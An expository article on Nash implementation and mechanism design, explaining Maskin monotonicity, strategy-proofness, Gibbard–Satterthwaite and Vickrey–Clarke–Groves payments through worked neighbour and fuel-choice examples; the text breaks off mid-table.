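# Nash implementation and why the utilitarian optimum cannot be delegated to one agent

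## Why knowing the best choice is not enough

Implementation theory, a branch of economics and game theory, studies how a group can get its best choice made when its members have their own interests. Most economists start with an institution, such as a market or a voting system, and work out what results from it. Implementation theorists start with the result they want and look for rules under which self-interested people will produce it. Leonid Hurwicz laid the groundwork in papers from 1960 and 1972, and Eric Maskin supplied the central theorem in a paper he circulated in 1977. They shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics with Roger Myerson. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), credits Maskin with the first general answer to the question of when a designer can make every stable result of a game a good one.

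In a small example, Ana, Ben and Dan share an empty plot that can become a playground or a car park. Ben and Dan each value the car park at 2 and the playground at 0. Ana values the car park at 0, and she values the playground at 3 if her need for it is mild or 6 if it is strong.

| | Ana | Ben | Dan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild: playground | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mild: car park | 0 | 2 | 2 | **4** |
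| Strong: playground | 6 | 0 | 0 | **6** |
| Strong: car park | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

All three know whether Ana's need is mild or strong and can calculate each option's total. Suppose they also agree in advance that they want the option with the larger total. They then want the car park if the need is mild (4 against 3) and the playground if it is strong (6 against 4).

If the group puts Ana in charge, she compares 3 with 0 in the mild case and 6 with 0 in the strong case, and picks the playground both times. If Ben is in charge, he compares 2 with 0 in both cases and always picks the car park, and Dan would do the same. If they vote, and each votes for the option they prefer, the car park wins two to one however strong Ana's need is. The group wanted a choice that changes with Ana's need, but under each of these procedures the choice stays the same.

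The size of the loss depends on who decides. If Ana decides, the group loses 1 when her need is mild. If Ben or the vote decides, it loses 2 when her need is strong. If the strong case has probability *p*, the expected loss is 1 − *p* with Ana in charge and 2*p* with Ben in charge, so Ana is the better delegate whenever *p* is above one third. Choosing the better delegate reduces the expected loss but doesn't eliminate it unless the group is certain which case it is in.

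Asking Ana how strong her need is and building accordingly does not help either, because she will say "strong" to get the playground. Ben, if asked about Ana, will say "mild".

### Private interest, no check, no common scale

Three separate things go wrong when the group tells one member to "choose the best total".

The obvious reason is that the chooser has a private interest. Ana knows that 3 is less than 4, but she gets 3 from the playground and nothing from the car park. Payments could change what she gains from each option, and by the early 1970s economists had found ways to set them.

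Private interest would be harmless, however, if someone outside the group could check the claim. Suppose a judge could observe whether Ana's need was mild or strong. The three could then sign a contract that names the car park for one case and the playground for the other, with a heavy fine for anyone who builds the wrong thing, and Ana's selfishness would no longer matter. Corchón (2007), in *The Theory of Implementation*, makes the point in general: if people could write the circumstances into an enforceable contract, they would reach their goal directly. They usually cannot, he argues, because the relevant circumstances are preferences and abilities, which are hard to describe and therefore easy to misrepresent. Ben and Dan may know perfectly well that Ana is lying, but a judge would hear their word against hers, and they have their own reason to say "mild". Serrano (2003), in *The Theory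 of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, gives the homelier case of a house renovation. Owner and contractor both know how many days the plumber failed to turn up, and no court can establish it. (What parties can still achieve by contract in that position later became a literature of its own.)

Ana will choose badly only if she is selfish and nobody can check her choice. She would choose well unsupervised if she cared equally about all three neighbours, or under a judge who could see everything, even if she were selfish.

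One difficulty remains even if Ana is honest. Someone has to add Ben's 2 to Dan's 2 and compare the total of 4 with Ana's 3, which makes sense only if all the numbers are on the same scale. The table gives no unit, and the choice of unit changes the answer to almost every question about this example.

If the numbers are money, Ana's 3 is the most she would pay to have the playground instead of the car park, and the outcome with the largest total is the *surplus optimum*. Money provides a common scale, but if Ana is poor, she may be willing to pay only a little for something she needs badly. The surplus optimum therefore may not be the choice that does people the most good.

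If the numbers are utility, meaning how much better off each person is, the outcome with the largest total is the *utilitarian optimum*, but the scale of the numbers is in doubt. As Serrano explains, a utility number represents a person's ranking of the options, and any transformation that preserves the order represents the ranking equally well. Choices between gambles reveal something about intensity, but multiplying a person's utilities by any positive number still changes none of that person's choices. Doubling Ana's numbers in the mild case makes the playground win, 6 to 4, though nothing about Ana has changed. This makes the utilitarian reading a problem, because any game among the neighbours works through their choices. Serrano proves that no such game can carry out a rule whose answer changes while everyone's rankings stay the same.

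### The terms, on the example

Implementation theorists have a fixed vocabulary for all this. The definitions here follow Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, a survey chapter.

A **state** is a full description of everyone's preferences. The example has two, mild and strong, and they differ only in Ana's number.

An **outcome** is what the group ends up with, including any payments. "Playground" is an outcome, and so is "playground, with Ana paying Ben and Dan 1 each".

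A **social choice rule** lists the best outcome or outcomes in each state. For the rule *F* that picks the outcome with the largest total, *F*(mild) = {car park} and *F*(strong) = {playground}. The braces denote sets, since a rule may allow ties. If Ana valued the playground at exactly 4, *F* would list both options. "Whatever Ana likes best" is also a social choice rule, and it picks the playground in both states. Theorists call such a rule *dictatorial*.

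A **mechanism** consists of a set of messages for each member and a fixed function *g* that maps each combination of messages to an outcome. In the vote, each neighbour's messages are "playground" and "car park", and *g* counts them. Putting Ana in charge is also a mechanism, in which only her message affects the outcome.

A **Nash equilibrium** is a combination of messages from which no member gains by changing only his or her own. Write $m_i$ for member *i*'s message, $m_{-i}$ for everyone else's and $u_i(a,\theta)$ for *i*'s payoff from outcome *a* in state θ. Then *m* is an equilibrium in state θ if, for every member *i* and every other message $m_i'$ that *i* could send,

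$$u_i(g(m),\theta) \ge u_i(g(m_i', m_{-i}),\theta).$$

With Ana in charge, the only equilibrium is for her to name the playground. The vote has more than one equilibrium. In one, Ana votes for the playground and the other two vote for the car park. A unanimous vote for the playground is also an equilibrium, in either state. Ben dislikes the result, but if he alone switches, the playground still wins two to one, so he gains nothing. This is an equilibrium by definition, even though it would be odd for Ben to vote that way, since a vote for the car park can never hurt him.

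In *Nash equilibrium and mechanism design*, Maskin (2011) describes Nash equilibrium as combining two assumptions, that people pursue their own payoffs and that they correctly forecast what others will do. He concedes that forecasts can be wrong and that many games have several equilibria, but argues that both problems shrink when somebody designs the game, because the players then know the rules exactly and the designer can look for a game with only one equilibrium. He also says that Nash equilibrium predicts behaviour well once players have enough experience of a game, which is less reassuring for three neighbours who will use their procedure only once.

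**Complete information** means that every member knows the state, knows that the others know it, and so on. The correct forecasts usually come from this knowledge. Ben can predict what Ana will do because he knows what she wants. The assumption is plausible for three neighbours, or for a home owner and a builder, but much less plausible for a city of a million.

A mechanism **fully implements** a rule if, in every state, its equilibrium outcomes are exactly the outcomes the rule selects. Putting Ana in charge fully implements the rule "whatever Ana likes best", but not *F*, because the only equilibrium outcome in the mild state is the playground.

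*Implementation Theory* (Palfrey, 1995) uses a mechanism to show why the words "exactly" and "every" matter. Each neighbour reports the state, and the group builds whatever *F* prescribes for the state that at least two of them report. If all three tell the truth, nobody can change the result alone, so truth-telling is an equilibrium in both states and gives the right outcome. Palfrey shows that with complete information and more than two members, the same approach works for any rule with a single best outcome in each state.

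The same argument applies when everyone lies. If all three report "mild" when the need is strong, no one can change the result alone, and the group gets a car park it should not have. Both options are therefore equilibrium outcomes in both states. With only two possible states, Palfrey's mechanism is equivalent to the majority vote, because reporting "strong" is a vote for the playground. He therefore splits implementation into two requirements, that the right outcome is an equilibrium and that no wrong outcome is one. When three or more people share complete information, almost all the difficulty is in ruling out the wrong outcomes.

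Some economists also use a looser standard, *weak* implementation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences defines it as requiring every equilibrium to be optimal, but not every optimum to be an equilibrium. The two standards differ only when the rule allows ties, so they are equivalent for *F*.

### Why the planner does not know the state

Theorists call whoever writes the mechanism the planner. Palfrey describes a "mythical agent" who has goals for the group but knows only which states and outcomes are possible, and cannot verify the true state even afterwards.

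Nash implementation assumes that the planner does not know the state, because a planner who did would have nothing to design, as Maskin explains in his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design* (2007). A government that knew the best mix of public goods could simply pass a law requiring it. But governments mostly do not know, because the best mix depends on what citizens want, and there is no particular reason to expect officials to know that. Citizens have this information, but they also have their own objectives.

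The assumption also covers groups with no planner in the ordinary sense. Ana, Ben and Dan might settle on a procedure in the spring, before Ana's need has become clear, as the framers of a constitution fix voting rules before anyone knows who will run. Or they might know the state all along but need rules that an outside court can enforce. Either way, they cannot make the rules depend directly on how strong Ana's need is. Serrano notes that in a contract between two parties, the parties design the rules and the outsider only enforces them. The theory leaves open where the goal comes from. Corchón observes that the "we" who want a certain outcome could be a democratic society or a dictator.

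The limits on the planner's ignorance matter a lot because, as Maskin and Sjostrom point out, implementation gets easier as the set of possible states gets smaller. In the playground example, the planner knows Ben's and Dan's numbers and knows that Ana's is either 3 or 6, so the set is about as small as it can be without becoming trivial.

Can a planner who does not know the state ever hit the target? Maskin answers with a case that has two people and two states. An energy authority must choose one fuel for Alice and Bob, who both know the state. Their rankings, from best to worst, are these:

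| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas |
| State 2 | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |

The authority wants a fuel that both rank first or second, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. If it asks each of them to name the state and tosses a coin when they disagree, Alice always says "state 2" because she prefers gas to oil in both states, and Bob always says "state 1" because he prefers oil to gas in both. The authority therefore always tosses the coin and chooses the right fuel half the time.

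Maskin then has them play a game instead. Alice picks Top or Bottom while Bob picks Left or Right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | oil | coal |
| Bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob does better with Left whatever Alice does, because he prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas. Alice expects Left and prefers oil to nuclear, so she plays Top and the outcome is oil. In state 2, Alice does better with Bottom whatever Bob does, because she prefers nuclear to oil and gas to coal. Bob expects Bottom and prefers gas to nuclear, so he plays Right and the outcome is gas. Each state has one equilibrium, and it gives the right fuel even though the authority does not know the state beforehand and neither player cares what the authority wants.

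The game works because Alice and Bob rank the fuels differently in the two states, so the same four options lead them to different moves. Ana, Ben and Dan each keep the same ranking of the playground and the car park in both states. Ana, for example, prefers the playground whether her need is mild or strong. If these are the only two options, nobody has a reason to act differently in the two states. If the numbers are amounts of money, the planner can add a charge to the playground. Given a choice between the playground with a bill for 4 and the car park with no bill, Ana takes the playground when it is worth 6 to her and the car park when it is worth 3.

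## Before 1977: truthful voting and payments

The bill for 4 works because the playground costs Ben and Dan a total of 4, and the planner in the example knows that figure. Most planners would have to ask, and for much of the twentieth century economists doubted that people would answer honestly.

Friedrich Hayek wrote in 1945 that the facts a central planner would need are "never for the whole society given to a single mind". Maskin and Sjostrom pair this with Paul Samuelson's 1954 argument about public goods, such as parks and street lighting, which everyone can use once they exist. Samuelson argued that no procedure could find the right amount of a public good, because each person has a selfish reason "to give false signals" and feign less interest than they have. In 1961, William Vickrey suspected that ordinary goods had the same problem whenever a buyer or seller was big enough to influence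 the market.

People overstate or understate their preferences, whichever benefits them. Clarke's *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (1971) showed that if a government charges each person in proportion to the demand they state, everyone understates their demand and the group gets too little of the good, even though all of them would gain from more. If people are charged nothing for their answers, they exaggerate instead, as Ana does when she says "strong" in both states.

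Leonid Hurwicz turned the suspicion into a theorem in 1972. He showed that when people trade goods they already own, and their preferences can vary widely enough, no rule can always make honest reporting everyone's best choice, leave no further gains from trade, and leave nobody worse off than they started. John Ledyard and John Roberts found a similar result for public goods in 1974. *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, 1979) credits Hurwicz with the term "incentive compatibility" for the problem of getting a rule carried out when people can gain by misreporting.

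Economists of the period wanted rules under which no member could do better by lying, whatever the others did. A message is a **dominant strategy** if it serves the sender at least as well as any other message, no matter what the others send. A rule is **strategy-proof** if reporting one's true preferences is a dominant strategy for every member. This standard is stricter than Nash equilibrium but much less demanding for the members, because Ben doesn't need to know anything about Ana or predict what she will do. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that the planner doesn't need to understand people's psychology either, beyond basic self-interest.

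### Voting without money

The majority vote between the playground and the car park meets the standard, since voting for the option you prefer can never hurt you. With a third option, it can. Suppose the neighbours could also plant a garden, and that they build the car park if each option gets one vote. Ana ranks the playground first, the garden second and the car park last. Ben votes for the car park, and Dan now prefers the garden and votes for it. If Ana votes honestly, the votes split three ways and the neighbours build the car park. If she votes for the garden instead, it wins two to one, which she prefers.

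No cleverer ballot would solve the problem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved it for all significant voting systems in which chance plays no role, and Mark Satterthwaite published his own proof in 1975. Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and Dominant Strategy Implementation in Economic Environments*, state the theorem with its conditions. Suppose that

- the rule picks exactly one option for every combination of rankings,
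- at least three different options can win, and
- members may rank the options in any order.

Then the rule is strategy-proof only if it is dictatorial over the options that can win.

If Ben's and Dan's ballots are fixed, the options Ana can bring about by changing her own ballot form her menu. Under a strategy-proof rule, her honest ballot must get her the best item on that menu, because otherwise she would cast whichever ballot did. Ben and Dan have menus too, and each person's menu depends on the other two ballots. With only two options, majority voting gives all three people the best item on their menus. With three or more options and no limit on rankings, no rule can do this unless one person's menu always contains every option that can win and everyone else's contains a single item. So, without payments, a rule for three or more options that always makes honest voting best for everyone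 must let one person decide the outcome.

All of the theorem's conditions matter. With only two options, majority voting makes honesty safe without a dictator, but this doesn't help Ana, because a ballot that records only a ranking cannot show the difference between 3 and 6. If the neighbours draw one ballot at random and follow it, honesty is always safe, although one person still decides. Limits on preferences can help more. *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (Brown, Stephenson and Velez, 2024) studied a rule for two people who divide twenty units of work and each have an ideal share. Neither person dictates and honesty is always safe, yet the laboratory subjects reached the intended division only about half the time. Some designers have simply relied on voters to be honest. Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a points system for elections in the eighteenth century, knew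 that voters could manipulate it and meant it for "honest men".

### Paying each member what the others gain

If the playground numbers are amounts of money, and each member's payoff is the value of the chosen option plus any money they receive, minus any they pay, then their preferences are *quasi-linear*. This rules out many rankings, because everyone prefers more money and an extra unit is worth the same to Ana whichever option the group builds. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem therefore no longer applies. Adding up the valuations still involves a judgement about how to compare people, and Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, make theirs explicit by assuming that an extra unit of money is worth the same to everyone.

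Vickrey had found a first use for this in his 1961 paper, in an auction where bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid decides whether they win but not what they pay, so they have no reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. *Incentive-based Decentralization*, a later survey, states the general principle, which is to charge each person the cost their choice imposes on everyone else, or pay them the benefit it brings.

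Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, reached the same principle from the problem of running a large firm. A head office divides a scarce resource among divisions, relying on their managers to report how productively they would use it. A manager who cares only about his own division's profit may gain from a false report. Groves has the head office pay each manager, on top of that profit, the amount the other divisions can expect to earn given all the reports, minus a fixed charge, which Groves compares to a franchise fee. The head office can calculate these payments from the reports alone, without knowing whether they are accurate.

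To apply this to the neighbours, write $w_j(k)$ for the value that member *j* reports for option *k*. The group builds the option $k^*$ with the largest total of reported values. Member *i* receives

$$t_i = \sum_{j\neq i} w_j(k^*) - h_i,$$

where $h_i$ may depend on the other members' reports but not on *i*'s own. If *i*'s true value for option *k* is $v_i(k)$, the member ends up with

$$v_i(k^*) + \sum_{j\neq i} w_j(k^*) - h_i.$$

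Nothing *i* says can change $h_i$. The rest of the expression is the total that the group maximises, but with *i*'s true value in place of the reported one. If *i* reports the true value, the group therefore maximises what *i* wants it to maximise. This holds even if the others are lying.

Green and Laffont use the simplest version, in which a group accepts or rejects a single project. In the neighbours' case, each member reports what the playground is worth to them compared with the car park. In the strong state, the honest figures are +6 for Ana and −2 each for Ben and Dan. The total is +2, so the group builds the playground, and each member receives the sum of the other two figures. Ana's sum is −4, so she pays 4. Ben and Dan each receive 6 − 2 = 4. Each member ends up 2 better off than with the car park, which equals the total gain to the group. If Ben exaggerates his loss and reports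 −5, the total turns negative, the group builds the car park, and he loses his gain of 2.

The scheme is expensive because it pays each member the group's entire gain. The planner pays out 8 and collects 4, so 4 has to come from outside. With *n* members, the outside money is *n* − 1 times the gain. Green and Laffont asked whether the information is worth that much, and considered questioning only a random sample. They found that the best sample size grows no faster than the cube root of the population. In their simulations, when the planner had no prior idea whether the project was worthwhile, the best sample was 238 people out of a million and 1,300 out of a hundred million.

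### The Clarke tax and the money it collects

A suitable $h_i$ turns the subsidy into a tax. Let $h_i$ be the largest total the other members could have had without *i*. Then *i* pays nothing if the group would have made the same choice without *i*, and otherwise pays an amount equal to the others' loss from the change. Clarke had designed a scheme of this kind in 1971 for deciding how much of a public good to supply. Economists now call the whole family Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms. With honest reports, the neighbours' taxes are as follows.

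| State and member | Others' best total without the member | Others' total under the actual choice | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild: Ana | 4 (car park) | 4 | 0 |
| Mild: Ben | 3 (playground) | 2 | 1 |
| Mild: Dan | 3 (playground) | 2 | 1 |
| Strong: Ana | 4 (car park) | 0 | 4 |
| Strong: Ben | 6 (playground) | 6 | 0 |
| Strong: Dan | 6 (playground) | 6 | 0 |

In the mild state, the group builds the car park. Ben and Dan each pay 1, because if either were absent, Ana's 3 would beat the other's 2. In the strong state, the group builds the playground and Ana pays 4. The planner works out this payment without knowing anything about Ben and Dan in advance.

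Two members can defeat the tax by acting together, a weakness that Green and Laffont point out for Groves's procedure in general. Suppose that in the strong state Ben and Dan agree to say the car park is worth 7 to each of them. The car park wins by 14 to 6. It would still have won by 7 to 6 without Ben, or without Dan, so neither pays anything.

A more basic problem is what to do with the money. Suppose the group shares each member's tax equally between the other two. In the strong state, Ana's tax of 4 then goes to Ben and Dan, 2 each. But Ben can falsely say that the car park is worth 3 to him. The playground still wins, by 6 to 5, but Ana's tax rises to 5 and Ben's half rises to 2.5, so he gains by lying. To keep everyone honest, the money must go to someone outside the group.

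If the neighbours get no benefit from that money, the tax leaves them with only 2 in either state. In the mild state they have a car park worth 4 to them and pay 2 in tax, and in the strong state they have a playground worth 6 and pay 4. A simple majority vote would have left them with 4 in both states, and letting Ana decide would have left them with 3 or 6. In this example, the tax always leads to the surplus optimum but leaves the neighbours worse off than either of the cruder procedures.

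Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that Groves's payments are the only ones that make honesty a dominant strategy and always lead to an efficient choice. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, showed that the same holds for many narrower sets of preferences, provided that values can vary smoothly. Only the choice of the terms $h_i$ could therefore balance the budget, and Green and Laffont showed in 1979 that in general no choice does.

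Two people are enough to see why. Let Ana value the playground at *a* and Ben value the car park at *b*, and write *S*(*a*, *b*) for the larger of the two numbers, which is the best total. The two Groves payments add up to

$$S(a,b) - h_A(b) - h_B(a).$$

For the budget to balance, this must be zero for every *a* and *b*, so *S*(*a*, *b*) must equal $h_A(b) + h_B(a)$. Then *S*(6, 2) + *S*(3, 4) must equal *S*(6, 4) + *S*(3, 2), because each sum contains the same four *h* terms. But the first sum is 6 + 4 = 10 and the second is 6 + 3 = 9, so no choice of $h_A$ and $h_B$ balances the budget for every *a* and *b*.

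For larger groups there are special exceptions, and Maskin and Sjostrom mention one that Groves and Martin Loeb found in 1975 for valuations with a particular quadratic form. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2012) shows that in the standard public project problem, no other Groves scheme that avoids a deficit leaves the members as a group with at least as much as the Clarke tax in every case and with more in some.

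Payments can balance if honesty does not have to be a dominant strategy. Kenneth Arrow, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, published a scheme in 1979 that pays each member the expected gain to the others from that member's report. The other members fund this payment, and they cannot reduce their contributions by lying because its size depends only on the recipient's report. Each member then does best on average by being honest, as long as the others are honest and everyone holds the same beliefs about how likely each valuation is. That is a demanding requirement, and Dasgupta and colleagues object to such schemes because the planner must know the probabilities members assign to one another's valuations.

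Daske (2018), in *Externality Assessments, Welfare Judgments, and Mechanism Design*, found a further limit when two people may like or resent each other's gains. Within a broad class of rules, only the rule that adds up their private payoffs and ignores those feelings can balance the budget whatever their shared beliefs are.

### How closely the planner must know the surplus

Another defect of the Clarke tax is that some neighbours would walk away if they could. In the strong state, Ben and Dan end up with 0 each, although the car park would have given them 2 each. *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities* (Nakamura 2026) adds the condition that nobody may end up worse off than under the status quo. With that condition, no strategy-proof scheme can always choose efficiently and avoid a deficit, let alone balance the budget exactly. Nakamura asks how much the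 planner would have to know to overcome this impossibility.

The answer concerns a single number, the largest total gain over the status quo. Call it *S*. With the car park as the status quo, *S* is 0 in the mild state and 2 in the strong one. Before anyone reports, the planner announces a number *r* as an estimate of *S*. With *n* members, the group leaves the status quo only if the reported gains add up to at least (*n* − 1)*r*/*n*. If it does, each member receives the sum of the others' reported gains minus that same threshold. This is a Groves payment, so honesty is a dominant strategy whatever *r* is, and each member gains

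$$S - \frac{n-1}{n}\,r.$$

Nobody loses as long as *S* is at least (*n* − 1)*r*/*n*. The members' gains add up to *nS* − (*n* − 1)*r*, and there is a deficit if this exceeds the *S* that is actually available, which happens when *S* is greater than *r*. The scheme therefore does everything required if

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,r \le S \le r.$$

In the strong state, the payments balance if the planner announces *r* = 2. The threshold is then 4/3, each neighbour gains 2/3, Ana pays 5⅓, and Ben and Dan receive 2⅔ each. If the planner announces 3, the threshold is 2, Ana pays 6, Ben and Dan receive 2 each, and the whole gain of 2 leaves the group. An *r* of 1.5 is too low, because the neighbours would gain 3 in total and the planner would have to add 1. An *r* of 4 is too high, and the car park stays. In the mild state, the car park stays and there are no payments, whatever *r* is.

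Nakamura proves that a wider range than this is not enough for the planner. He also proves that, to balance the budget exactly with at least three alternatives, the planner must know *S* exactly whenever it is positive. He does not rule out that information about something other than the total might also work.

The range narrows quickly as the group grows. The top is twice the bottom with two members, one and a half times the bottom with three, and about one per cent higher with a hundred. In Nakamura's example, two farmers dispute a boundary, and a mediator uses land records and crop yields to estimate what a settlement would be worth. The mediator need not know which boundary is best or what either farmer thinks of it. The farmers report honestly whatever the estimate, so a bad estimate also becomes apparent afterwards. But the mediator has a reason to guess high, because a high estimate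 avoids a deficit, though it leaves the farmers with less. Nakamura does not model the mediator's own interests.

### Letting Ana make offers

Unlike the farmers' mediator, the neighbours already know one another's valuations. They can use this knowledge by putting Ana in charge, with the car park as the default. The group builds the playground only if Ana offers Ben and Dan payments that both accept.

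Ben gets 2 from the car park and nothing from the playground, so he accepts any payment above 2, and so does Dan. Their consent therefore costs Ana 4 plus a few pennies, so she faces the same choice as under the bill for 4. In the mild state she makes no offer and the car park stays. In the strong state she pays and the group builds the playground. Ana chooses the surplus optimum in both states, no money leaves the group, and nobody is worse off than under the default.

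This works for any number of options. Let *d* be the default and suppose that Ana proposes option *k*. To win consent she must make up each neighbour's loss, $v_j(d) - v_j(k)$, or she can collect the difference if a neighbour gains. She is left with

$$v_A(k) - \sum_{j\neq A}\bigl[v_j(d) - v_j(k)\bigr] = \sum_j v_j(k) - \sum_{j\neq A} v_j(d).$$

The last sum is the same whatever she proposes, so she does best by proposing the option with the largest total value. As with a Groves payment, she takes the effect on the others into account, but here she does so because they can reject her proposal.

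In the strong state the group gains 2 and Ana keeps all of it. If Ben made the offers in that state, he would propose the playground, charge Ana 6, pay Dan 2 and keep 4, which is 2 more than the car park gives him. The group builds the same thing either way, and whoever makes the offers takes the gain. The right to make offers is worth 2*p* on average, where *p* is the probability of the strong state, so the neighbours could sell it to Ana in advance for up to that much and share the proceeds. The default also affects who pays. If it were the playground, Ben and Dan would each have to pay Ana 2 in the mild state to get her to agree to the car park.

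The procedure also depends on what Ana knows. Suppose her need is strong, so the playground is worth 6 to her, and Dan's price is 2, but Ben's is equally likely to be 2 or 3.5. The playground is the better choice either way, since the two prices total at most 5.5. If Ana offers Ben 3.5, he always accepts and she gains 0.5. If she offers him a little over 2, he accepts half the time, and she gains about 1 on average. She therefore makes the low offer, and half the time the group keeps a car park it should have replaced. Ana also needs enough money to pay them. If she can raise only 3, the playground never gets built, however badly she needs it.

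If Ben and Dan reply at the same time, it is an equilibrium for both to refuse even a good offer, since one acceptance changes nothing without the other. If they reply in turn, Ben accepts a good offer because he knows that Dan will accept it after him.

All of this assumes that Ana can make one final offer. If the neighbours can haggle, Ben may insist that he needs 4. Ana would still pay 4 to him and 2 to Dan, though she would gain nothing. But if Dan also insists on 4, the total price rises to 8 and the deal fails. Clarke saw this kind of bluffing as the main obstacle to bargaining in small groups. In large groups, he thought the cost of getting everyone's agreement would stop the bargaining before anyone could bluff.

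## 1977: Maskin's monotonicity condition

Ana's offers work only because she knows what Ben and Dan will accept. If the neighbours know that much about one another, a planner can ask all three for the state and ignore a lone dissenter, as in Palfrey's mechanism. But then it is an equilibrium for all three to report the same false state, just as it is for all three to report the true one.

Baliga and Sjöström (1999), in *Interactive Implementation*, describe a variant in which each member names an outcome instead of a state, and the planner carries out any outcome named by all the members or all but one. Suppose that all three neighbours write "car park, and Ana pays Ben 100". If Ana alone writes something else, the other two still agree, so she still pays. The unanimous vote is therefore an equilibrium in both states, as is a unanimous vote for any other outcome. This mechanism would be enough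 for a planner who could choose which equilibrium people play. Baliga and Sjöström find it "unpalatable" to assume that the planner can do this, so they require every equilibrium to be good.

Serrano thinks truth-telling is a natural focal point, an equilibrium that people find because it stands out, but this is a weak reason to expect the neighbours to settle on the truth. When Ana's need is strong, the truthful equilibrium requires Ben and Dan to report "strong", although both want the car park and reporting "mild" could never hurt them. If both switch to "mild", they get it.

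Bad equilibria also occur outside such thought experiments, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences lists several. In an election, a candidate may lose only because voters expect him to lose and don't want to waste their votes. In a double auction, a buyer and a seller each name a price and trade if the buyer's is higher. This game has infinitely many equilibria, with gains from trade ranging from the most that any procedure could achieve down to zero. In auctions of a divisible good where all winners pay the same price, Robert Wilson found equilibria in which the bidders divide the good at a very low price. Each bids aggressively for anything less than the share he expects, so the others have no reason to try for more. Paul Klemperer, an auction theorist, blames this kind of tacit collusion for trouble in the British electricity market.

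### Why the fuel game works, and a case where no game does

Maskin wanted to know which rules a planner can carry out without leaving any bad equilibrium. In his example, the energy authority uses a game that always gives it the right fuel. Alice and Bob play Top and Left in state 1 and get oil. In state 2, Alice would switch from Top to Bottom to get nuclear power, which she ranks last in state 1 and first in state 2. Bottom and Right give gas, the right fuel in state 2, but in state 1 Bob would switch from Right to Left to get nuclear power, which he ranks last in state 2 and first in state 1. The game works because, in each case, one player can switch to an option that becomes attractive exactly when the outcome should change.

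Maskin then alters the rankings so that no such option exists:

| | Alice | Bob | Best fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| State 2 | gas, oil, nuclear, coal | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | nuclear |

The only change in state 2 is that Alice ranks nuclear above coal. Maskin stipulates which fuel is best in each state, but a sensible authority could make the same choices by awarding 9 points for a first place, 6 for a second, 4 for a third and 2 for a last. Oil then beats nuclear by 12 to 11 in state 1, and nuclear beats oil by 13 to 12 in state 2. Gas gets 11 in both states, and coal gets fewer.

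No game can implement this rule. Suppose one did. Then some pair of messages, one from Alice and one from Bob, would give oil and be an equilibrium in state 1. Now suppose they send the same messages in state 2. Bob's ranking is the same as before, so he still has no reason to change his message. Alice would change hers only to get gas, the only fuel she now prefers to oil. But she also prefers gas to oil in state 1, so if changing her message could get her gas, the pair would not have been an equilibrium there. The pair is therefore an equilibrium in state 2 as well, and it gives oil when the authority wants nuclear.

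The argument assumes nothing about the game, so adding messages, rounds of discussion or a cleverer table would not help. Alice changes her mind only about two fuels that she ranks below oil in both states, which gives her no reason to move away from oil.

### The condition and the proof

To state the condition in general, take member *i*, outcome *a* and state θ, and collect every outcome that *i* likes no better than *a*:

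$$L_i(a,\theta) = \{\,b : u_i(a,\theta) \ge u_i(b,\theta)\,\}.$$

This is *i*'s **lower contour set** at *a*. In the original fuel example, Alice's lower contour set at oil contains oil, coal and nuclear in state 1, but only oil in state 2. With the altered rankings, it contains oil, coal and nuclear in both states.

If the set in state θ′ still contains everything that it contained in state θ, then *a* has not fallen in *i*'s ranking relative to anything. A rule *F* satisfies **Maskin monotonicity** if an outcome that is best in one state, and falls in nobody's ranking in another, is still best there. In symbols, as Maskin and Sjostrom write it, for every outcome *a* and all states θ and θ′,

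$$a \in F(\theta) \ \text{ and } \ L_i(a,\theta) \subseteq L_i(a,\theta') \text{ for every } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a \in F(\theta').$$

The condition only restricts when a planner may drop an outcome. If the planner drops *a* when the state changes from θ to θ′, there must be a person *i* and an outcome *b* such that *i* likes *a* at least as much as *b* in θ but strictly prefers *b* to *a* in θ′. When there is such a person and outcome, the planner may keep *a* or replace it.

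Every rule that a game fully implements in Nash equilibrium is monotonic, and the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose a mechanism implements *F*, and *a* is best in θ. Then some combination of messages *m* is an equilibrium in θ and gives *a*. Let $M_i$ be member *i*'s menu, the set of outcomes that *i* can bring about by changing only his or her own message. Since *m* is an equilibrium, the menu contains nothing that *i* prefers to *a*, so $M_i \subseteq L_i(a,\theta)$. If *a* falls in nobody's ranking on the way to θ′, then

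$$M_i \subseteq L_i(a,\theta) \subseteq L_i(a,\theta') \quad \text{for every } i.$$

So in θ′, too, no agent's menu contains anything that agent prefers to *a*, and *m* is still an equilibrium. Because the mechanism implements *F*, all its equilibrium outcomes in θ′ belong to *F*(θ′), including *a*.

The proof uses both requirements of full implementation, that the right outcome is an equilibrium in θ and that θ′ has no bad equilibria. If a planner requires only a good equilibrium and there are three or more members, the planner can use the mechanism that ignores a lone dissenter, and the rule does not need to satisfy Maskin's condition. The proof holds for any number of members, including just Alice and Bob.

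A monotonic rule must be ordinal, since an outcome cannot fall when no ranking changes. But many ordinal rules fail the test, including some very ordinary ones. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives an example for plurality rule, under which the option with the most first places wins. Seven voters rank three options:

| Voters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | *a*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *b*, *c* |
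| 4, 5 | *b*, *a*, *c* | *b*, *a*, *c* |
| 6, 7 | *c*, *b*, *a* | *b*, *a*, *c* |

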